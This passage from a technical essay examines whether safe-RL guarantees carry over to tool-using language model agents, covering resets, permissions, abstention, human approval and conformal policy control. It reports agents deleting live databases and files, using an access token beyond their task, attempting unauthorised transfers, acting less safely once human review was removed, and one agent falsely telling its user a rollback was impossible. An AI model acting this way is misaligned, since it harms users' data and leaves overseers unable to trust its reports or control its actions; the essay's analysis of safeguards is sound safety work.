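- **Smooth policies.** A small change in the parameters must change the answer probabilities only slightly, with known bounds.
- **Reliable judgments.** The probability of each verdict must be a known, increasing function of the answer's true score, and errors must average out over many judges. A type of harm that all judges overlook would violate this.
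- **A way back from the limit.** Whenever some margins are small, there must be a direction that increases all of them at once.

With high probability, every margin then stays above c·η throughout training, and the margins of the altered policies stay above half of that. The constant c shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. If the best direction back increases each margin at half the largest possible rate, c is 0.04 for one constraint and about 0.000001 for three.

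Under further conditions, the algorithm gets within about ε of the best safe policy, using on the order of

1/ε⁶ + d³/ε⁵ answers and 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷ judgments,

where d is now the number of trainable parameters. Chen and colleagues emphasize that the leading terms do not depend on d, but this matters only for extremely small ε. With ε = 0.1 and just eight parameters, the formula gives about 330 billion judgments, almost all of them from the second term. For all the parameters of a model with 3 billion, it gives more than 10^54.

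The experiment trained only eight parameters, added to a frozen model with 3 billion. It simulated 256 noisy judges using helpfulness and harmlessness scores from two other models. Over 300 steps and three runs, no policy violated the constraint, and the smallest estimated margin was 0.025. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5 percent of its policies had negative estimated margins. Each run of the safe method used about 157 million simulated judgments, far fewer than the theoretical figure for ε = 0.1 but far more than people could provide.

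The method also does not solve the problem of rare answers. Its convergence guarantee depends on a constant that measures how strongly the parameters affect the answers the model gives. If the right answer has a probability of one in a million and the model chooses only between a right and a wrong answer, this constant is at most 0.000002. Reducing the corresponding error term to 0.1 then requires an η of about 2 × 10^(−7). Since the number of answers required grows as 1/η⁶, the model would need on the order of 10^40 answers. The constraints would hold throughout, but the model would barely improve in any realistic amount of time.

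The most important limitation is that the constraints apply to expected values. Suppose a harmless answer scores 1, a harmful one scores 0, and the average must be at least 0.95. A model that gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time meets the constraint with a margin of 0.04, yet it produces about 10,000 harmful answers in a million, which may all be responses to the same kind of prompt. Raising the required average to 0.999999 would allow only one harmful answer in a million, but the margin could never exceed one millionth, and measuring it that precisely would take on the order of a trillion noisy judgments. Even then, any single answer could be harmful, so the method does not satisfy a hard constraint. Developers can discard a harmful answer before anyone uses it, but they cannot do this with an agent whose outputs take effect immediately.

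## Language model agents acting in open-ended environments

When a language model has tools, its output can take effect immediately. Suppose an agent maintains an online shop's computer system. It can edit files, run commands, query the customer database and send emails on the live system while customers place orders. Nobody could list the states this system can be in, and it is never in exactly the same state twice. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows how well the assumptions behind the earlier guarantees fit such an agent.

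### Resets and undo

Part of this environment can be reset. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which is the text it works from, from the state of the outside world. Developers can always restore the context by cutting the text back to an earlier point, but they can restore the world only after some kinds of action. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns both the context and the world to a checkpoint while keeping a memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool to request a rollback when its approach isn't working. In a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, these rollbacks come close to the resets between episodes that most proofs assume.

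Effects that leave the sandbox are harder to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three conditions for undoing an action exactly:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever acted can write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An email to customers violates the third condition once it is delivered. Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft reversibility labels for 536 tools that agents can call. They judged that 333 of these tools change nothing, and put 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class. The labels are uncertain, because when one of the two researchers rated a sample of 148 tools, again with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the draft. Of the other 73, 67 were more pessimistic than the draft.

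The experiments also show that an exact reset can do harm. Restoring a saved copy of a file erased the edits a colleague had made since. Deleting a database table that the agent had created returned the database to its earlier state, but could also delete a row someone else had added in the meantime. Similarly, restoring last night's backup of the shop's database would lose today's orders. The theory doesn't account for this harm because it assumes that only the agent changes anything between resets.

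*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) recounts three cases in which resets nearly failed and the data survived because of a safeguard the agent couldn't reach. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes and told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback worked. In February 2026, an agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club along with its automated snapshots, and Amazon's support staff recovered the data from an internal copy a day later. In April, an agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume holding both the database and its backups, and the hosting provider restored the data from its own backups.

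In another case, Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups recovered only part of the data. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Among the reports that made clear whether recovery was possible, 23 percent described a total loss and 17 percent a partial one. People are probably more likely to report serious losses, so the share of all mistakes that cause such losses may be much lower.

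Accidents of this kind rarely involve an attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm in real use. Sixty-two of these 72 involved no attacker, and the most common harm was data loss, with 32 cases. Such catalogues can't be used to calculate an accident rate because they leave out runs in which nothing went wrong.

### Bounded harm

Most of the earlier proofs limit the damage one mistake can do, but on a computer, a single command can affect everything the agent has access to. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted about 466 files per second, too fast for anyone watching to save most of them. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server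 deleted months of work.

Designers can use permissions to limit the damage an agent can do, and these limits don't depend on the model's judgment. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in simulated workplaces, and three tried to transfer $5 million that they should not have sent. The transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money, and a spending limit would also have blocked them.

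Agents often have more access than their task requires. The agent at PocketOS found an access token in an unrelated file and used it. The token allowed far more than the task needed. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 42 percent of reports involve harm outside the project the agent was working on. Narrower access would prevent much of this harm, but agents often have good reasons to use files outside the project, such as a user's settings. Limits on quantity also give little protection against leaks, because a single leaked password can expose a whole system.

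### Doing nothing as the safe action

Many of the earlier algorithms need an action known to be safe, and for a software agent the obvious candidate is to quit. Designers can tell the agent in its instructions that it has this option. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 models in 144 high-stakes scenarios and found that doing so made them substantially safer.

Stopping is safe only if the agent has left nothing half finished. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancel first and then find that no suitable seat exists. In one such task, seven models cancelled the flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Doing nothing then leaves the user without a flight. This is an unsafe state in the constrained MDP sense, because every available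 action is bad.

Designers can often prevent such states by changing the order of the steps. The agent could reserve the new seat before giving up the old one, or prepare all its changes on a copy and apply them together. Reordering doesn't help when waiting is harmful, for example while an intruder is copying the shop's customer records. Like the abstaining agents described earlier, an agent that always stops learns nothing about the actions it avoids.

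### Signs of danger

In the chemical reactor, the agent could see the pressure approach the limit. An agent deleting files has no such warning, because a command that deletes the wrong folder can produce the same output as one that deletes the right folder. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear inside the current one. An agent that mistakes a junction for an ordinary folder can delete files stored far from the ones it means to remove.

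Tool developers can label their tools with warnings, such as that a command is destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels to their own scale for 481 tools, and the converted label differed from their draft rating for 118 of them. For 20 tools, an agent that relied on the developers' labels would have skipped an approval that the draft ratings required.

Agents also overlook warnings they have already seen. Liu and colleagues wrote 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other differs in a single detail, such as a missing instruction or two records that disagree, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs, and the average was 45.7 percent. Models responded correctly in 80.6 percent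 of the tasks where they should have acted, but in only 59.1 percent of those where they should have held back.

When the reason to stop emerged only during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after the model had already received the relevant information from a tool. The models were no more careful when a mistake would have changed something, correctly holding back in 58.5 percent of such tasks, compared with 61.8 percent of those that only asked for a report. Newer models may do better, but progress has been uneven across generations. Anthropic's and Google's models became better at holding back, whereas GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at holding back.

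### Recognizing unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues' agent acts alone only when its situation is close to one in which it has already asked for help. This requires a measure of distance under which nearby situations call for similar actions. The text of a command does not provide one, because "./data" and "/data" differ by a single character, but deleting the first removes a folder inside the current project, while deleting the second may remove one that the whole system relies on. The task pairs in *AgentAbstain* show the same problem on a larger scale, since changing one detail reverses the right decision.

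A model's internal activity might provide a better measure than the text itself. *AP-OOD* (2026) compares five methods for detecting text unlike a model's training data, using a language model with 160 million parameters. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar text, the best method rated the unfamiliar one as stranger 87 percent of the time on average. However, a detector has to judge each text separately. When one type of error was held to 5 percent, the other averaged 56 percent, ranging from 1.5 percent for Twitter posts to 91 percent for a collection of reports.

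Even a few missed cases can undo the guarantee, and a detector that flags half of all familiar situations would keep the agent asking indefinitely. These figures are only a rough guide, because larger models may give better results and an agent's situation includes more than one text.

### Exploring an unfamiliar system

Instead of similarity, other guarantees assume a simple class of candidate models that contains the true one (realizability). Both conditions are hard to meet at once for the shop's system. Files and databases follow fixed rules, which a simple class might capture. But the system also has local exceptions that accumulated over years, such as a script that fails if someone renames a certain folder. If each of 500 commands could have its own unrelated exception, the eluder dimension would be at least 500, and trying one command would reveal nothing about the others. A class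 without such exceptions would be simpler but probably wouldn't contain the true model.

No experiment directly measures whether the class of models an agent implicitly considers includes the truth. The closest evidence concerns how agents behave when their expectations don't fit a new environment. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed agents in three text-based environments (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) and let them explore for up to 100 steps without a task. They measured what share of the important places, objects and possible actions each agent discovered. Three small open models found 22 to 31 percent on average, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 49 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5 percent.

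Ye and colleagues also gave each agent's findings to the same small model, which then attempted tasks in these environments. Claude's findings raised the small model's success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while those of the open models lowered it slightly. Training on tasks alone made exploration worse, reducing one model's coverage from 28.5 to 18.8 percent. When training alternated between tasks and rewarded exploration, the model completed 77.2 percent of tasks, compared with 73.9 percent after training on tasks alone. It completed 79.5 percent when it could explore first.

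Small models explore poorly even in a bandit problem. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model choose among several arms 500 times. At ordinary settings, it settled early on an inferior arm, and in 85 to 90 percent of runs it never chose the best arm in the second half of the run. Their method has the model list several different actions, then picks one at random, increasingly favouring those the model gives a high probability. This cut regret from about 90 to 28.7, compared with 25.7 for posterior sampling and 17.6 for a standard optimistic algorithm.

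More deliberate exploration can also help agents go beyond what their base model normally achieves. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a short plan before each action and varied the plans more than the actions. On a set of programming problems, the base model solved 69 percent at least once in 2,048 attempts. Ordinary training reached a success rate of 64 percent, while training with varied plans reached 73 percent. The model trained with varied plans must therefore have solved some problems that the base model failed in all 2,048 attempts, though the base model may still have given those solutions a tiny probability.

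These results suggest that poor exploration can be overcome. However, all these agents explored environments where mistakes did no lasting harm. A reward for discovering every possible action also encourages the agent to find out what the dangerous ones do, which is the problem Cohen and colleagues identified for asymptotically optimal agents.

### Asking a person

The shop's owner could act as the agent's mentor if the agent asks at the right moments. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) stopped recorded agent runs at risky points and had 20 models choose the next step. When the agent could safely do what the user wanted, the leading models acted unsafely in 5 to 7 percent of cases. When it couldn't, and should have asked, refused or suggested something else, they acted unsafely in 27 to 40 percent of cases, and other open models did so in 58 to 83 percent. Three language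 models judged whether each step was safe. In a validation sample, a slightly larger panel of language models agreed with people on safety 79 percent of the time.

Shang and colleagues also changed one feature of a scenario at a time. When they removed the chance for someone to review an action before it took effect, models acted unsafely in 45 of the 86 cases they had previously handled safely. In one example, models that had been reluctant to share customers' personal data went ahead once the user had approved the sharing in advance and was no longer available. The theory instead requires an agent to be more careful when nobody can correct it.

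A fixed rule can determine when to request human approval, so the agent doesn't have to. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent. It would have triggered approval requests for 1,904 of 8,761 actions, or 22 percent. A rule like this triggers requests at a constant rate, so their total number grows linearly over time. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks less often over time, but this again depends on a reliable measure of similarity and may take very long if situations differ in many ways.

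People may stop answering long before that. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off approvals because the interruptions slowed them down. Their agents could reach live databases, and two of the agents deleted temporary tables there. The developers had meant to rebuild those tables, so no data was lost. This is a single anonymized case, but it shows how questions can become rare even when the agent has learned nothing.

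A mentor's answers also have to be right. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a tool call will do to the user's files. A user who approves a command without understanding it doesn't meet the theory's conditions for a mentor.

### Conformal policy control

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs neither a correct model of the environment nor a measure of similarity. The method starts with a safe policy π₀, whose average harm is within a user-set tolerance α, and a new policy π, which may perform better but may also be unsafe. Although the agent doesn't know what an action will do, it knows how likely each policy is to take that action. It can therefore use records of the safe policy's actions to work out how far it may move towards the new policy.

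For a chosen limit β, the agent uses the policy

π_β(a | x) ∝ min( π(a | x), β · π₀(a | x) ),

where x is the situation and a the action. A small β gives the safe policy, and a large one gives the new policy.

Suppose the shop's agent has to free up disk space. The safe policy archives each old file with probability 90 percent, compresses it with probability 9 percent and deletes it with probability 1 percent. The new policy frees more space by archiving with probability 20 percent, compressing with probability 30 percent and deleting with probability 50 percent. The owner has records of 1,000 decisions by the safe policy, including 90 compressions and 10 deletions. Two of the compressions and four of the deletions caused harm.

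To estimate the risk of π_β, the agent gives each recorded action a weight w, which is the action's probability under π_β divided by its probability under π₀. If π_β deletes 7.4 percent of files, each recorded deletion counts 7.4 times. The agent may use β only if

(Σ wᵢ·ℓᵢ + w_max·B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ α.

Here ℓᵢ is the harm in record i, B is the greatest possible harm and w_max is the largest weight the next action could have. The terms with w_max set the next action's harm to B, which makes the estimate cautious when there are few records. The table shows the result with harm counted as 0 or 1.

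| β | Archive | Compress | Delete | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (safe policy) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 37% | 56% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 9.3% |
| 50 (new policy) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 24.4% |

The agent raises β from its lowest value and stops before the estimate first exceeds α. With a tolerance of 5 percent, it stops at a β of about 4.1. With only 100 records in the same proportions, the terms with w_max alone would raise the estimate for β = 4 to at least 6.9 percent, and the agent would have to stay closer to the safe policy.

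The model doesn't need retraining to follow π_β. The agent draws actions from the new policy, rejects some of them, and draws again after each rejection. With β = 4, it accepts every proposal to archive or compress a file but only 8 percent of proposals to delete one.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected harm of the next action is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where ε measures how much the choice of β depends on any single record, in relative terms. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 6.9 percent. The extra term can matter when the safe policy has rarely tried the risky action. In the example, one more harmful deletion among the ten would lower β from about 4.1 to 3.4.

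The guarantee requires that harm is bounded, that the agent can calculate its own action probabilities, and that the safe policy sometimes takes every action the new one might take. As with coverage by a base model, the method can make rare actions common but cannot introduce new ones. If the safe policy never deletes files, π_β never does either, for any β. The guarantee doesn't require harm to be linear or smooth, or the true function to belong to a particular class.

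### When the agent's actions change its data

After the first round, the agent's new records come from π_β, which deletes files more often than the safe policy does. Treating all records as if they came from the safe policy would give the deletions too much weight. Prinster and colleagues correct for this by weighting each record against the mix of policies that produced the data. Suppose half the records come from the safe policy, which deletes 1 percent of files, and half from π_β, which deletes 7.4 percent, for an average of 4.2 percent. When the agent evaluates a candidate policy that deletes 10 percent, each recorded deletion counts about 2.4 times, instead of the 10 times it would count if all the records were treated as coming from the safe policy. The agent has more evidence about deletions than before, so it can judge policies that delete more often.

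The theorem uses exact weights, which account for every order in which the data could have arrived. Computing these is infeasible, so the experiments approximate all past policies by a single mixture.

This correction handles changes in what the agent does, but the theory assumes that the situations it faces keep coming from the same distribution. If deleting one file crashes the shop's server, every later task starts on a broken system, and the old records no longer describe the agent's situation. The assumption therefore rules out traps, much as resets do. Prinster and colleagues suggest recalibrating when situations begin to shift, but this can't undo the harm from an action that has already caused the shift.

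In their experiments, caution sometimes improved performance. In one, an agent chose which data to learn from while aiming to keep forbidden choices to 20 percent. It met this target on three datasets, and in some cases predicted more accurately than an agent without the limit. In another, a small language model designed sequences in a test that imitates protein engineering. Without a limit, over 80 percent of its designs were soon unusable. Limits that allowed more than 60 percent of designs to be unusable led to slightly better designs than no limit at all, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

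Tolerances such as 5 percent are acceptable when an unusable design only wastes a trial, but they would be far too high for a live database. At 5 percent, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions may cause harm in about 50 of them. A much lower tolerance requires far more data. With a tolerance of one in a million, even the safe policy would pass the test only after 999,999 records without any harm. The guarantee is also an average over situations, so nearly all the harm could fall on one kind of file.

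### What designers can enforce

Designers can create some of the conditions these guarantees require, but others must already hold in the world. In practice, it matters whether anyone can check a condition before the agent takes a risk.

| Assumption | What makes it true | How to check it safely |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | Backups and sandboxes | Restore a backup |
| Bounded harm | Permissions and spending limits | List everything each credential can reach |
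| Safe default | Changes applied all at once | Interrupt the agent at random in a sandbox |
| Competent mentor | Choice of person, and that person's knowledge | Test the person on known cases |
| Visible danger | Partly the tools, partly the environment | Only for dangers someone has thought of |
| Smooth risk | The environment | No general way |
| Realizability | The environment and the choice of class | No general way |

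Enforcement can fail too. PocketOS had backups, but they were on the same volume as the database. Testing recovery on a deleted copy of the volume would have revealed this. No such test can show that risk varies smoothly, because the agent would have to try the actions that might be dangerous.

The conditions that designers can enforce are enough to limit the damage from each mistake. Suppose the agent works on a copy of the shop's system, the owner applies its changes once a day, and a backup the agent can't access records every order within an hour. If the owner notices a bad change the same day, the shop loses at most an hour of orders and some working time. This limit holds even if the agent has a completely false picture of the system, but it doesn't imply that mistakes become rarer. A regret bound could show that they do, but it would also require realizability or another assumption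 about what the agent can learn. Conformal policy control can keep the average rate of harm low without realizability, but it needs stable situations and doesn't drive the rate to zero.

The assumptions of smoothness, realizability and a good measure of similarity can support much stronger guarantees. With them, an agent can certify actions nobody has tried, satisfy a hard constraint outside its initial safe set, and rely on its mentor less and less. But if any of these assumptions is false, the agent may certify a harmful action with great confidence, and there may be no sign of the error in its data beforehand.

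It therefore seems best to base safety on the conditions designers can enforce and to use the others mainly to save effort. An unreliable detector of unfamiliar situations can still help the owner decide which reversible changes to review first, because after a miss the owner only has to restore a file. The owner should not rely on it to decide whether the agent may email every customer or delete the last copy of the accounts. The owner would have to keep approving each of those actions, however long the agent had worked without a mistake.
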